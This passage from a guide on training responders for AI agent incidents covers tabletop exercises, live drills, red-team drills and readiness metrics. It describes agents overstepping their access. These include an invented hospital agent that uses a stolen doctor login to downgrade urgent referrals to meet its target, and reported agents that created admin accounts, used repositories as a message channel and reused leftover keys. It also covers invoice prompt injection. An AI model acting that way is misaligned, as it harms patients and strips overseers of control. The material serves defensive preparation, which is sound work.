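| Speed | A few payments an hour | Hundreds a minute | One payment in several thousand, for two weeks |
| Tools | Staff can halt the agent and read its logs | The control panel for halting agents is down, but staff can revoke payment credentials | Staff can disconnect the agent but cannot read its logs or undo the update |

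Staff could contain all three incidents by blocking the agent's payments in the payment system, which the agent does not control. The bank can practice this general function in ten-minute drills until everyone on call can do it.

Responders have to work out the rest for each incident. If the bank's own model is at fault, issuing new credentials won't help, because the agent that receives them will still split invoices. Other agents trained the same way may also have learned to do this. If an attacker hid instructions in an invoice, the model may be working normally, and a clean copy would follow the same instructions as soon as it opened the invoice. Responders then have to find that document and every other agent that reads the same mailbox.

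When the fault comes from a supplier's update, nobody is giving the agent bad instructions and it isn't evading anything, so the logs available to the bank may look normal. Responders must infer from a few misdirected payments that the fault lies outside the bank and probably affects other customers, and decide how far to trust the supplier's assurance that it has fixed the update. Stopping all payments may be too disruptive, since it would delay thousands of correct payments for each wrong one it prevented. Staff could instead check account numbers against older invoices and hold only the payments that don't match.

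Organisers should mix these features in later exercises. If every night-time alert is an outside attack, staff will learn to use the time of day as a clue, which could mislead them in a real emergency. With three sources, three first signals, three speeds and three sets of tools, there are 81 combinations. At one exercise a quarter, the bank would need more than 20 years to run them all, so it has to choose a few that differ as much as possible. At least one exercise should involve a harmless event, such as an unusual batch of payments that a manager did approve, so that staff don't learn to expect an emergency every time.

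After each exercise, organisers should explain what caused the incident and ask what it had in common with earlier ones. The pilots with varied practice received such explanations, so their success doesn't show that variety alone is enough. New staff may need a simple, predictable version first, because someone who cannot yet find the payment block will learn little from a puzzle about using it. Landman and colleagues did not test when to introduce variety.

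The bank should also leave one combination of failures out of practice, such as a fast-moving fault at the supplier while the control panel is down, and use it later as a test. If staff handle it well the first time they see it, they have probably learned skills that apply beyond the scenarios they practised.

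## Tabletop exercises

In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through a fictional incident while organisers look for gaps in the participants' knowledge and the organisation's plans. The exercise needs only a room, a story and someone to lead the discussion. Few organisations could afford varied exercises every quarter if each one needed copied systems and a team of role-players.

The standard American method comes from *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), a government manual for exercises on any kind of hazard. The manual distinguishes a tabletop from three other discussion-based exercises. In a seminar, experts present a plan to people who need to know about it. In a workshop, participants write or revise a plan. In a game, players follow rules, often in two or more teams, and explore the consequences of their decisions. A war game is a game in which one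 side plays an adversary.

In a tabletop exercise, people apply what they already know, including any existing plan, to a fictional event. A hospital with no plan for a misbehaving AI agent should start with a workshop instead, because a tabletop would mostly reveal that the plan is missing.

### Building the exercise

Organisers start with objectives, which determine who must attend and what must happen in the scenario. Evaluators need to be able to check whether participants met each objective, so "improve awareness of AI risk" would be too vague. In HSEEP's example, city staff must issue a public alert within 15 minutes of learning of a chemical spill, as their emergency plan requires. For an AI deployer, an objective might be that participants name one person who is authorised to suspend the agent and explain how to reach that person at night.

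To test who may suspend an agent, the organisers need the on-call engineer, the executive who would claim that authority and the manager whose work would stop. The people who plan the exercise normally don't take part as players, because they know what will happen.

The scenario should be plausible and hard enough to test the objectives. It doesn't need an attacker. According to *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026), a presentation for the investment firm IQT, 95% of 169 publicly reported AI incidents between 1988 and 2021 involved no attacker. Those incidents predate today's agents, but they are a good reason not to make every scenario a hack.

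Organisers then divide the story into injects, pieces of new information that they release one at a time. An inject can be a phone call, an email or a page from a log. *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (2026) describes a platform that automatically delivers injects to teams of students, who answer emails from fictional stakeholders under time pressure. Printed cards also work. Most injects should require a decision, because participants can otherwise discuss a dramatic development at length without committing to anything.

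During the exercise, a facilitator presents the injects and keeps the discussion on the objectives. HSEEP recommends an experienced facilitator, who should remind participants that nobody will be blamed for a bad decision. For important questions, the facilitator can ask everyone to write down an answer before anyone speaks. Otherwise the chief executive may answer first and everyone else may agree.

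Evaluators watch without leading the discussion, using a guide that lists the tasks participants should perform. Immediately afterwards, the players discuss what went well and badly in a "hotwash". The facilitators and evaluators then compare notes in a separate debrief and write an after-action report. *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (2026) warns that organisers pay most attention to planning and running an exercise and too little to reflecting on it.

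### A two-hour exercise for a hospital

In this invented example, a hospital uses a supplier's AI agent to manage outpatient appointments. The agent may book and move appointments, but only doctors may decide how urgent a referral is. The hospital has told the agent to minimise the number of urgent patients who wait more than two weeks. The agent has found a doctor's login in an IT helpdesk ticket and is using it to reclassify urgent referrals as routine, so those patients no longer count as urgent.

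The eight participants don't know this. They are the IT manager on call, the bookings manager, a senior doctor, a nurse manager, a lawyer, a press officer, the executive on duty and a supplier representative. After a ten-minute briefing, they receive an inject every 12 minutes.

| Minute | Inject | Decision | Answer evaluators look for | Common wrong turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Thursday, 4:10 p.m. A clerk notices that a patient with suspected cancer has to wait 11 weeks. According to the records, a doctor changed the referral to routine. The doctor denies it. | Is this an incident? | Open an incident and check what else that login has changed | Correct one appointment and assume that somebody slipped |
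| 22 | 4:40 p.m. The login has downgraded 140 referrals in three weeks, mostly at night. The changes came from the server that runs the agent. | Should the hospital stop the agent before it knows the cause, and who may order this? | A named person suspends the agent, and IT staff revoke its credentials and the doctor's login and preserve the logs | Reset the doctor's password and look for an outside hacker |
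| 34 | 5:05 p.m. The bookings manager warns that without the agent, nobody will confirm Friday's 600 appointments. | How can the clinics keep running? | Keep the agent suspended, print Friday's lists and call in staff to phone patients | Turn the agent back on and ask someone to watch it |
| 46 | 5:30 p.m. The supplier says its agent has no permission to change urgency and so can't be responsible. It offers to reset the agent anyway. | Should the hospital accept? | Refuse until staff have copied the agent's logs and memory, and ask for the supplier's incident team | Accept a reset that may erase the evidence |
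| 58 | 7:00 p.m. A journalist asks why the hospital told a cancer patient to wait. | Whom should the hospital contact first? | Doctors review all 140 referrals, the most worrying first, and staff call those patients while the lawyer checks reporting duties | Spend the evening on a press statement |
| 70 | Friday, 8:00 a.m. The supplier has found the login in a helpdesk ticket and deleted the ticket. The executive wants the agent back by noon. Another agent, which drafts letters, can read the same tickets. | Who may approve a restart, and on what conditions? | A named person approves it only after staff have removed other logins from tickets, changed the agent's target and checked the second agent | Restart because the stolen login no longer works |

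The exercise compresses almost 16 hours into 72 minutes. The hotwash starts at minute 82 and lasts 33 minutes, which leaves five minutes of the two-hour session for feedback forms. One evaluation summarised in *Educating, training, and exercising for infectious disease control* found that a tabletop identified major gaps but that two hours was too short for it to be really effective. If time runs out, organisers should drop an inject and keep the hotwash.

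The second inject tests whether participants can stop a system they don't yet understand. Brennen notes that finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks, and recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before deployment for what to do with the system until the cause is found. If nobody mentions such a plan at minute 22, evaluators should find out whether the hospital needs to write one or train its staff to remember the one it has.

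Some groups will still be looking for a hacker at minute 34. The facilitator can then use a spare inject, such as a junior engineer asking which server the agent runs on, and the evaluators should note that the group needed help. Other groups will suspend the agent right after the first inject. That may be a sensible precaution, and the facilitator should let them and adapt the later injects.

The last inject recreates the pressure to restart too soon, as OpenAI did in July. In the hospital scenario, the supplier has removed the login, but the agent still has the same reason to use it. If it finds another way to change referrals, it will probably change them again.

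### What a tabletop can and cannot reveal

Tabletops are good at exposing disagreements that nobody knew about. If the facilitator asks all eight participants to write down who may suspend the agent and gets three different names, the hospital learns within a minute that its decision rights are unclear. Someone can ring the supplier's emergency number during the exercise and find that it reaches a sales office that closes at five. Participants may also discover that two plans conflict, for example if the security plan disconnects a server from the network that the clinics' backup plan needs to print Friday's lists.

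Health services have often used exercises to find gaps in plans and procedures. In *What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?*, Skryabina, Reedy and colleagues (2017) reviewed 86 studies of tabletops and other exercises. Finding such gaps was among the benefits organisations reported most often.

Tabletop exercises show little about how long a response would take, because participants only discuss it. Someone can say "we revoke the agent's credentials" in seconds, but in a real incident somebody has to find the credentials, get permission and make sure no copy still works. OpenAI's shutdown of its model in July took days, but participants in a tabletop would probably have recorded it as a single decision.

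Discussion also doesn't show whether the engineer can carry out the shutdown, or how people behave when they are tired, frightened or alone. Participants are usually awake and in the same room, and they know it is an exercise. Airline pilots' trouble with unexpected emergencies is a reason not to treat a good discussion as proof that the team would respond well.

### Evidence from health emergencies

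Most of the evidence on whether tabletop exercises work comes from medicine and public health. Skryabina and colleagues reviewed 86 studies and found that people generally knew more and felt more confident just after an exercise. Only a few of the studies reported long-term effects on people's work or on the response to a real emergency, and it was unclear whether the gains lasted.

*Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness* counts what 13 studies of tabletop exercises measured. Ten asked for participants' reactions, ten measured learning and eight scored performance within the exercise. Only four measured changes in behaviour afterwards (two studies) or results for the wider system (three studies, including one that measured both). Both can be measured without a real emergency, so at most four of the 13 studies could have tested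 performance in one.

The quality of the research is also a problem. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025) found 15 relevant studies, ten of which evaluated a single exercise. Only six gave enough information to meet more than half of the reviewers' quality criteria. *Hospital preparedness exercises for paediatric mass casualty incidents* (Baxter, Ahmed and Lee, 2026) found the risk of bias too high for definitive recommendations. There is even less research on cybersecurity tabletops. *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises* (2024) found only six papers that evaluated the exercise itself.

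Tabletops may still work despite the weak evidence for them. Their effect is hard to test because major emergencies are rare and researchers can't assign them to hospitals at random. But in March 2017, health services in Manchester held two exercises about a mass casualty attack, and in May a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena. One exercise, Elsa, was a tabletop. The other, Socrates, ran in real time, with staff distributing and treating simulated casualties.

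Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, surveyed 86 health workers, 79 of whom had responded to the bombing. Five of the 13 who had attended the tabletop (38%) said it had made a difference to their ability to respond, compared with 24 of the 28 who had attended Socrates (86%).

This comparison favours practice in real time, but it is based on only 13 people, eight of whom had attended both exercises. Elsa was also mainly for commanders, while most survey respondents had operational roles, so Elsa may have helped commanders who didn't respond.

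People who had attended either exercise felt better prepared by their training than those who hadn't, but rated their own performance about the same (4.06 and 3.94 on average). That could mean the exercises produced more confidence than skill. But staff who hadn't attended worked alongside colleagues who had, which could have reduced the difference.

In interviews, responders gave specific examples of what they had learned. One had kept operating theatre space free for head injuries because of an exercise, and said that this saved lives. Both exercises had tested a new plan for distributing casualties among hospitals, which the health service used on the night. Skryabina and Betts's team calls its findings strong objective evidence, which is too strong a description for a study that relies on people's own accounts. Still, the findings make it plausible that exercises can improve a real response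 soon afterwards.

The 86% figure does not show that exercises need expensive realism, because Socrates used the Emergo Train System, in which staff move symbols representing patients around boards. In *Benefits of low-fidelity simulations like Emergo Train System (ETS)*, Ratwatte, Skryabina and colleagues (2025) concluded that such simulations can provide many of the same learning benefits as full-scale exercises at much lower cost. An AI deployer could use some of this approach by putting technical staff and executives in separate rooms, letting them communicate only by phone, and running part of the tabletop in real time.

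### Does it build false confidence?

Critics can point to *Disaster Preparedness Training for Emergency Medicine Residents Using a Tabletop Exercise* (Sena, Forde and colleagues, 2021). In this study, 18 trainee emergency doctors in New Jersey attended a two-hour session with short lectures and an hour-long tabletop about a disaster at a sports arena. Their confidence in handling such an event rose from 2 to 4 on a five-point scale, but their average score on a knowledge test barely changed, from 63% to 64%. Everyone who completed the second survey thought that a tabletop was an effective way to teach.

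The study is too small to settle the matter. Twenty-two doctors answered the first survey and 13 the second, the two knowledge tests had different questions, and the researchers could not match individuals' answers. The exercise was mainly about organising a response, so the doctors may have been right to feel more confident about dividing up roles. A multiple-choice test on triage would hardly detect an improvement in that skill, and the researchers did not measure it separately.

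Other studies found that knowledge did improve. *Effect of a Tabletop Program for Training Emerging Infectious Disease Responses* found that nurses at small and medium-sized hospitals scored significantly higher after the training. In *Multi-stakeholder disaster healthcare training as a figurine-based tabletop simulation in coastal Karnataka* (2026), 78 health workers and administrators in India also made large gains on a questionnaire, but their programme included lectures, which may explain some of the improvement.

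It is therefore unproven that tabletop exercises generally create false confidence, but organisers often collect evidence that cannot settle the question. *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* reports that after national pandemic exercises in the Cook Islands and Mongolia, more than 85% of participants agreed that "we are better prepared". They would presumably have said the same if the exercises had only made them feel better prepared. An executive who sees that figure may also conclude that the organisation does not need a more demanding test.

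Defenders of tabletops can reply that no single session has to prove much, because tabletops take few enough staff hours to repeat. In the hospital example, eight participants, a facilitator and two evaluators spend two hours each, or 22 staff hours. If preparation takes another 40 hours, the first session takes 62 staff hours. Running the same exercise for four groups takes 128, or an average of 32 per session. The hospital could then include the night staff, who might otherwise never take part.

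Tabletop exercises are easy to repeat, so they can reach more people and cover more scenarios. Repetition alone doesn't correct overconfidence, though, and several smooth discussions could increase it. To help correct it, the facilitator can ask each participant, before they leave, to estimate how long it would take to revoke the agent's access. The next day, an engineer revokes access on a test copy while someone keeps time, and everyone receives the result. If participants guessed five minutes and it took 50, they will be justifiably less confident.

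### Injects written by AI

Preparation is the largest single cost in this example, and language models could reduce it by drafting scenarios and injects. *Building Resilience in Immature Organisations Against Cyber Crises Through Immersive Training* (Parenthoën, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that drafts injects during an exercise. When a simulated computer system fails, a model can write a message from a fictional employee or customer who depends on that system, along with the responses the facilitator should expect. The facilitator can edit or reject the draft, and players see it only if the facilitator sends it.

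The team used the tool in six of its 28 exercises for French companies, hospitals and public services. Facilitators said it made their work easier. But the people reporting this had developed the exercises and did not measure whether participants learned more. The exercises also combined discussion with hands-on work on simulated computers, so the result may not apply to ordinary tabletop exercises.

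Evidence from elsewhere is just as preliminary. *Can a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model Be Used to Create Mass Casualty Incident Simulation Scenarios?* found that scenarios drafted by ChatGPT and revised by people might match the quality of manually written ones, but it was a feasibility study, too small for a proper comparison. In a small pilot with graduate students, *AgentBnB* (2025) showed mainly that a cybersecurity tabletop supported by language models was workable.

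There is therefore no good independent evidence yet that AI-written injects prepare responders better. They could still be worth using if they save time, because a facilitator can check a draft in a minute or two. The main thing to check is that the inject is consistent with the simulated system, since Parenthoën's team found that contradictions between the two were highly disruptive. A model could easily write a contradictory inject if its prompt doesn't mention that the hospital has already suspended its agent. Organisers should also consider running a small model on their own machines, since a realistic scenario may describe weaknesses that the organisation hasn't fixed.

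## Live drills and red team drills

A hospital can use a live drill to find out whether its on-call engineer can suspend its booking agent at three in the morning, which it can't learn from even a good tabletop exercise. In the drill, the engineer has to actually do it while organisers keep time and check the result.

People use "red teaming" and "drill" for several activities, and a company can do a lot of red teaming without training a single responder.

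| Activity | What happens | What the organisation learns | Who practises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model red teaming | Testers try to get harmful outputs from an AI model | How the model behaves | The testers |
| Penetration testing | Testers search a network for weaknesses | Which flaws to repair | The testers |
| Red team drill | A team plays the adversary against the responders | Whether responders notice and what they do | The responders |
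| Procedure drill | Responders carry out one task, such as a shutdown | Whether they can do it, and how fast | The responders |

Only red team drills and procedure drills train responders directly, but a test's name can mislead about what it covers. Supervisors at the European Central Bank (ECB, 2025) describe what financial regulators call "threat-led penetration testing" as a way to assess detection and response as well as protection. After the July incident, OpenAI promised continuous red teaming by AI agents to find weaknesses in its research systems, but its published plan doesn't mention drills for staff to practise using its new tools for halting tests.

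### Rehearsing one procedure

The easiest live drill to run is an unannounced page at a weekend. Organisers pick a time at random, check that no real incident is open and send a page through the usual system. The responder acknowledges it, logs in, finds the workload named in the page and phones the person who could approve a wider shutdown. The drill ends after that call, before anyone halts anything.

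A 40-hour working week covers less than a quarter of all hours, so most emergencies that occur at random times will start when responders are at home. If a responder takes 12 minutes to wake up and answer, and another eight to log in, only ten remain of the 30 minutes that OpenAI allows for ruling out a false positive. Calling responders at home as a drill reveals expired passwords and wrong phone numbers, which are easy to fix, but unlike a planted test alert, it does little to test their judgement.

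A timed halt tests whether responders can actually stop a running workload:

1. Engineers start a harmless workload and run copies of it on several machines.
2. An organiser tells a responder to stop every copy, and starts the clock.
3. The responder uses the real controls to halt the copies, revoke their credentials and cut their network access.
4. A colleague who knows where all the copies are checks whether any are still running and whether the old credentials still work.
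5. The responder restarts the workload with new credentials.

The clock should run until the colleague finds no copies still running. If a responder halts 39 of 40 copies in five minutes and the last one after three hours, containment took three hours.

Issuing the halt command may be a small part of responding to an AI agent incident. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts agents had created and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories agents had used to exchange messages. Once responders can do the basic drill, organisers can add unexpected accounts and a copy of an agent that is missing from the official list.

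Restoring a system from backup takes longer to rehearse. Staff assume the main copy is lost and restore a backup onto isolated machines. They replace the passwords and keys, compare the data with a trusted record, and ask an ordinary user to complete a task, timing the drill until the user succeeds.

Staff also need practice in choosing which backup to restore. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that in the intrusions the security firm Mandiant investigated in 2025, intruders had been inside for a median of 14 days before anyone detected them, so last night's backup may well contain their tools. For espionage, the median was 122 days. A hospital that keeps backups for only 30 days might have no clean one in at least half of such cases. Ransomware groups also attack backups and the services that manage logins, so staff should rehearse a restoration in which their usual logins don't work.

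Responders can easily skip replacing the keys when everyone wants the service back. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's storage, and used them to regain administrator access. A team that restores a clean system but keeps its old keys risks the same result.

A day of manual operation involves staff who may never have thought of themselves as responders. A manager chooses a department, tells staff the date, and decides what would end the drill early, such as a delay to an urgent patient. On the day, the manager withdraws the AI system and records how much work staff finish and how many mistakes they make.

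In the invented hospital exercise, a good answer was to suspend the agent and call in staff to phone the patients booked for Friday's 600 appointments. At four minutes a call, that takes 40 staff hours, or more than 13 hours each if only three people are free on Thursday evening. A group around a table can easily miss this, but an hour of real phoning would make it obvious. A live drill also gives staff practice at work the AI usually does. Since the patients are real, the first attempt should probably cover one clinic for one morning, with the AI system ready to resume.

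### Causing failures on purpose

Software companies have long rehearsed failures on live systems. Google's engineers began the Disaster Recovery Testing programme in 2006. Kripa Krishnan, who ran it, described it in *Weathering the Unexpected* (2012) as an annual, company-wide event lasting several days, in which organisers cause or simulate failures in computer systems and business processes. In one exercise, staff struggled to find out who could approve a large emergency purchase of fuel for backup generators, a problem that testing the generators alone would not have exposed.

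Fault injection means deliberately causing a small failure to see whether a system keeps working. Engineers choose a measure of normal service, such as how many videos start each second, and predict that it will hold steady. They break a small part of the system, watch the measure, and stop if it falls too far. Netflix's best-known tool for this, Chaos Monkey, shuts down randomly chosen servers. The company described it in 2011 and ran it during working hours, when engineers were there to fix any problems.

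Fault injection, or causing failures on purpose, trains responders only when the failure reaches a person, so they get no practice if the software repairs itself, as Netflix intended. To give staff practice, an AI lab could switch off a monitor in a test environment and time how long they take to notice that its reports have stopped. The evidence for these methods comes mostly from the companies that use them. The methods also deal mainly with broken machines, whereas an AI system might try to get around the repair.

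### A red team against the response team

Financial regulators have developed the most detailed rules for drills against an adversary. The Bank of England has used its scheme, CBEST, since 2014. The European equivalent is TIBER-EU (Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming). According to Danmarks Nationalbank, Denmark's central bank, an EU law called DORA has required significant financial companies to take such tests since January 2025. Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026) reports that around 80 banking groups have already received notice that they must take them.

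Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU framework* (2025), a bank first agrees with the authorities which critical functions to test and sets "flags" for the testers to capture, such as the ability to alter payment records. An outside firm then studies who might attack the bank and writes at least three scenarios, including one threat each to a service's availability, the accuracy of its data and the confidentiality of its data. Testers attack the bank's live systems for at least 12 weeks, while the defenders don't know that a test is under way. According to the Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide*, a whole CBEST project takes nine to twelve months on average.

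A small control group inside the bank knows about the test and manages it. The Bank of England wants the group to consist of senior people at the top of the bank's incident escalation chain, usually with one expert for each system under test. That way, if defenders catch the testers and want to call the police, the request will reach someone who knows it is a test. Testers are supposed to tell the regulator if they suspect the bank has warned its own security team.

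Testers have less time than real attackers and must obey the law, so they sometimes get stuck. The control group can then give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, and the test moves on to the next stage.

An AI lab that mainly wants to train its responders could start the drill with a leg-up. The control group would give human testers an agent's real credentials on a copied system, and the testers would use them to do things nobody had assigned to the agent. This skips the break-in and could shorten the drill from months to a day. It also lets responders practise recognising one of their own agents as the intruder. Banks' tests in 2025 often used similar scenarios, in which a malicious employee or compromised supplier started with legitimate access.

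However, human testers are much slower than a large group of agents. Organisers can make up some of the difference with a script that produces hundreds of suspicious events in a few minutes. The script needs no AI model and follows only the instructions its programmers wrote.

### Reviewing the drill together

After a TIBER-EU test, the red team and the defenders, known as the blue team, work through the test together. Security staff call this purple teaming. The ECB made it compulsory in its 2025 update to TIBER-EU.

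The attackers and defenders first write separate reports. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Blue Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) requires defenders to list the actions they detected at each step of the attack. The two sides then replay the attack. During purple teaming, they can examine moves that neither side had the chance to make, including other ways the defenders could have responded. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) allows up to ten weeks after testing ends for this.

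Responders may forget within ten weeks why an alert looked harmless, so organisers should interview them the same day and compare their answers with the logs later. Suppose the red team misused a credential at 02:10, a monitor raised an alert at 02:14, and the responder opened it at 02:31 and dismissed it at 02:40. A faster monitor could have saved at most four minutes. The responder took 17 minutes to open the alert, which may be a staffing problem, and then spent nine minutes reaching the wrong conclusion. The most useful question for the review is what information would have changed the responder's mind.

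The two sides can also cooperate during the test. In "catch-and-release", defenders who keep catching the testers report each suspicious sign through a private channel. If the testers confirm that it is theirs, the defenders unblock the account or machine and the test continues. A sign the testers do not recognise might come from a real intruder. The arrangement can give defenders several attempts and quick feedback, which a single secret test rarely offers.

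### What the tests have found

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) collects findings from 13 tests. The testers succeeded with 469 tactics, or about 36 per test. Poorly tuned monitoring made some firms less able to detect the attack early, and some firms were poor at detecting data leaving their networks. Some helpdesks did little or nothing to check callers' identities.

These results show that well-funded, closely supervised organisations still have basic weaknesses. They are weaker evidence of how well people respond to attacks. After each attack, testers assess the firm's detection and response, partly with quantitative measures, but the Bank doesn't publish the share of attacks that defenders detected or how long detection took. The 469 successes are also hard to interpret without the number of failed attempts.

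In an older test, a red team from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, stayed in a federal agency's network for five months and then told the defenders itself, according to ITPro's *CISA breached a federal agency as part of its red team program*. The assessors blamed poor log collection and analysis, bureaucracy and decentralised teams. Better-trained responders could have done little about most of these problems. This is also a single case, and it presumably made the news because it was so bad.

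In real intrusions that Mandiant handled, the median time before detection rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025, although the share that organisations first noticed themselves also rose, from 43% to 52%. Both figures leave out intrusions that remain undiscovered, so neither is a true detection rate. OpenAI's agents spread through Hugging Face's systems within hours, so even detection much faster than 14 days would be too slow.

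Criminals are also giving responders less time. Often one group breaks in and then hands over to another, which does the damage. Kutscher reports that the median time between the break-in and the hand-over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. A drill that gives responders all afternoon to consider a minor alert is therefore out of date.

Some evidence suggests that organisations improve after red team drills. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, reports that US military commands almost always do better in later assessments, and credits the recommendations it makes after each one. However, DOT&E also judges the results, and the commands may have repaired their networks without their staff getting better at responding. At the Eurofi meeting, one official said that live tests provide insights "that traditional testing cannot deliver" and help senior managers understand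 what is at stake. That is plausible, but it is a supporter's impression. None of this evidence compares tested organisations with similar untested ones in a real emergency.

### Risks and safety rules

Drills on live systems can cause the harm they are supposed to prepare people for. The ECB lists system crashes, interrupted services, and lost or disclosed data among the risks. The safeguards below combine the ECB's rules with others that AI drills need.

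| Risk | Safeguards |
|---|---|
| An outage or lost data | Check that backups work, use an isolated copy where possible, and let the control group halt the drill at any time |
| Confusion with a real incident | Look for open incidents before starting, log everything the red team does, and treat anything missing from the log as real |
| A harmful overreaction | Follow what responders are planning, and reveal the drill before they disrupt a vital service or call the police |
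| Distress among staff | Agree the rules with staff in advance, ban threats and bribes, and give people time off after a night page |
| Leftover tools and passwords | Remove the tools, change the passwords and label any backups made during the drill |
| A live AI model that escapes | Use a person or a script to play the adversary |

In an announced drill, everyone should know a stop word that ends it immediately and a different phrase that means something real has happened. That way, a nurse who sees a patient's record vanish can raise the alarm without first finding the control group. Stop words don't work in a secret drill because participants don't know there is anything to stop, so the control group has to watch for trouble on their behalf.

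If a real attack begins during a secret test, the ECB allows the control group to suspend the test or reveal it, so that defenders can tell the attack from the test. Staff who have just been through several drills may also assume that a real intruder is the red team. The control group can check whether it is within minutes if it has a complete log of the testers' actions.

The ECB suggests revealing a test when defenders overreact and are about to disrupt a critical function. This makes sense for a bank's payment system but is harder to apply to AI emergencies, where responders should often pause a system on suspicion. If the control group steps in whenever someone tries to stop the system, staff will learn that stopping it was a mistake. Organisers should build the drill around a workload they can do without, and let responders stop it.

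Drills risk causing distress mainly when they are secret, because people may be upset to learn that colleagues watched them struggle with a fake emergency. TIBER-EU contracts forbid testers to blackmail, threaten or bribe employees. An organisation can go further by asking staff for general consent to unannounced drills, which the radiologists in the mammography study gave, and by promising that a poor result won't affect anyone's pay or promotion.

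Cleaning up after a red team drill matters more where AI agents work. Under TIBER-EU, testers must remove their backdoors, delete or change any passwords they compromised, and plan for old backups that may contain their tools. A forgotten tool might go unnoticed for years at a bank, but at an AI lab, an agent looking for a way to finish its task could find it within days, as agents did with the material left in Artifactory.

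A capable AI model would be the most realistic adversary, but using one could cause a real incident. The July breach grew out of a test that OpenAI intended to keep isolated. If organisers have a good reason to use a live model, they should run it on separate machines with no connection to the internet or to the company's other systems, give it only fake credentials, and set an automatic time limit. One person's only job should be to watch the model and cut the power if necessary, and that person should test the cut-off before the drill starts.

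### Announced or unannounced

The main argument for surprise drills is that responders need to be able to recognise an emergency, which the airline pilots struggled to do when stalls were unexpected. Defenders who suspect a test may also depart from their normal procedures, and the ECB gives this as a reason to consider ending the test's secrecy.

In an older report, DOT&E criticised military exercises because leaders seldom let participants experience realistic cyberattacks, for fear of spoiling the rest of the training. The office said this gave both troops and leaders "a false sense of confidence". It has since found that many commands are making their exercises more realistic and need more red teams to do so.

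However, secret tests need a control group and a lot of preparation, so few organisations can hold them often. Responders also can't ask questions or try again during one. Someone who has never halted a workload will learn more from ten attempts in an afternoon of announced drills than from failing one secret test. Announced drills are also safer because participants can warn the organisers about risks they missed.

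A compromise is to tell staff that a drill will take place at some point in the next three months. If the team also receives nine real severe alerts in that period, only one alert in ten will be a drill, so staff have little reason to treat any of them as fake. With only one real alert, half will be drills, and staff will be much more tempted to assume an alert is fake. When real alerts are this rare, the first steps should be the same for drills and real incidents, as with planted alerts.

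An organisation can learn more by running the same drill both with and without warning. Suppose a responder halts a workload in six minutes when expecting the order, but takes 25 minutes when the alert is a surprise. The extra 19 minutes are spent answering the page, understanding the alert and deciding to act. More practice with the commands could save only part of the other six.

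## Measuring readiness and acting on what exercises find

A timed drill shows how long responders took, but managers may hear only that the drill took place. Activity measures count effort, such as exercises held or staff trained, while performance measures record results, such as how quickly responders noticed a problem. Activity is worth tracking because people who never practise are unlikely to improve, but it is weak evidence of how well responders would perform in an emergency.

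### Activity and performance

Suppose a bank runs four unannounced drills in a year for its AI incident team. It also asks the team to judge 20 sample alerts, ten from emergencies and ten harmless.

| Measure | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises held | 4 | 4 |
| Responders trained | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Median time to notice | 10 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Median time to the right decision | 30 minutes | 3 hours |
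| Median time to containment | 1 hour | 7 hours |
| Alerts classified correctly | 18 of 20 | 11 of 20 |

The bank met both activity targets but missed every performance target. On classification, the team did barely better than random guessing, which would get ten right on average.

These figures depend on when the clock starts. It should start at the first sign of trouble that organisers plant, because starting it when someone answers the page leaves out delays caused by a slow monitor or a sleeping engineer. Organisers should also write down the right decision before the drill and report the slowest result alongside the median. For classification, they should count misses and false alarms separately, because if one alert in 100 signals an emergency, a team that dismisses every alert still classifies 99% of them correctly.

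As with tabletop exercises, participants' opinions are usually available before any of this. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Operation Vital Signs Recap* (2026) described the initial feedback on a 2026 exercise for the US health sector as strongly positive while the formal analysis was still under way.

### How little a few drills prove

A team that passes all three of its drills may still be unreliable. If its true failure rate were 63%, it would pass each drill 37% of the time and all three about 5% of the time, so by the usual 95% standard, three passes cannot rule out a failure rate that high. After n passes and no failures, the highest plausible failure rate by the same standard is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

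| Drills passed without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

Three drills are too few to rule out a 63% failure rate, though that doesn't mean a rate that high is likely. The formula also assumes that the drills are independent and as hard as a real emergency. If the same people repeat the same scenario, even 59 passes are much weaker evidence than the table suggests.

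An organisation that runs a ten-minute shutdown drill every week can collect 59 results in little more than a year. It can't run exercises that involve the chief executive that often. These larger exercises are more useful for finding faults than for measuring readiness, since a single failure can be enough to reveal a fault.

### Nuclear power as a model

Nuclear power has some of the strictest rules for emergency training. Under long-standing US rules, control-room operators must requalify at least every two years, taking a written examination in each cycle and an operating test every year. Each plant must hold an emergency exercise every two years, which federal inspectors evaluate, and run drills in between. In an emergency, staff have 15 minutes to classify the event once the signs are available, and another 15 to notify state and local authorities.

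The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tracks performance in drills and exercises separately from participation in drills. According to the NRC's *Drill Evaluation* (2002), the performance indicator covers classifying the emergency, notifying the authorities and recommending how to protect the public, for example by evacuation. An AI lab could score similar tasks by checking whether staff judged an incident's severity correctly, told the right people and recommended the right containment.

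The performance score is the share of these tasks that staff completed accurately and on time over the previous eight quarters. Under the long-standing thresholds, a plant that scores at least 90% is in the green band and receives only routine oversight. Below 90% it enters the white band, and below 70% the yellow band, with more oversight at each step. The thresholds for participation by key staff are 80% and 60%.

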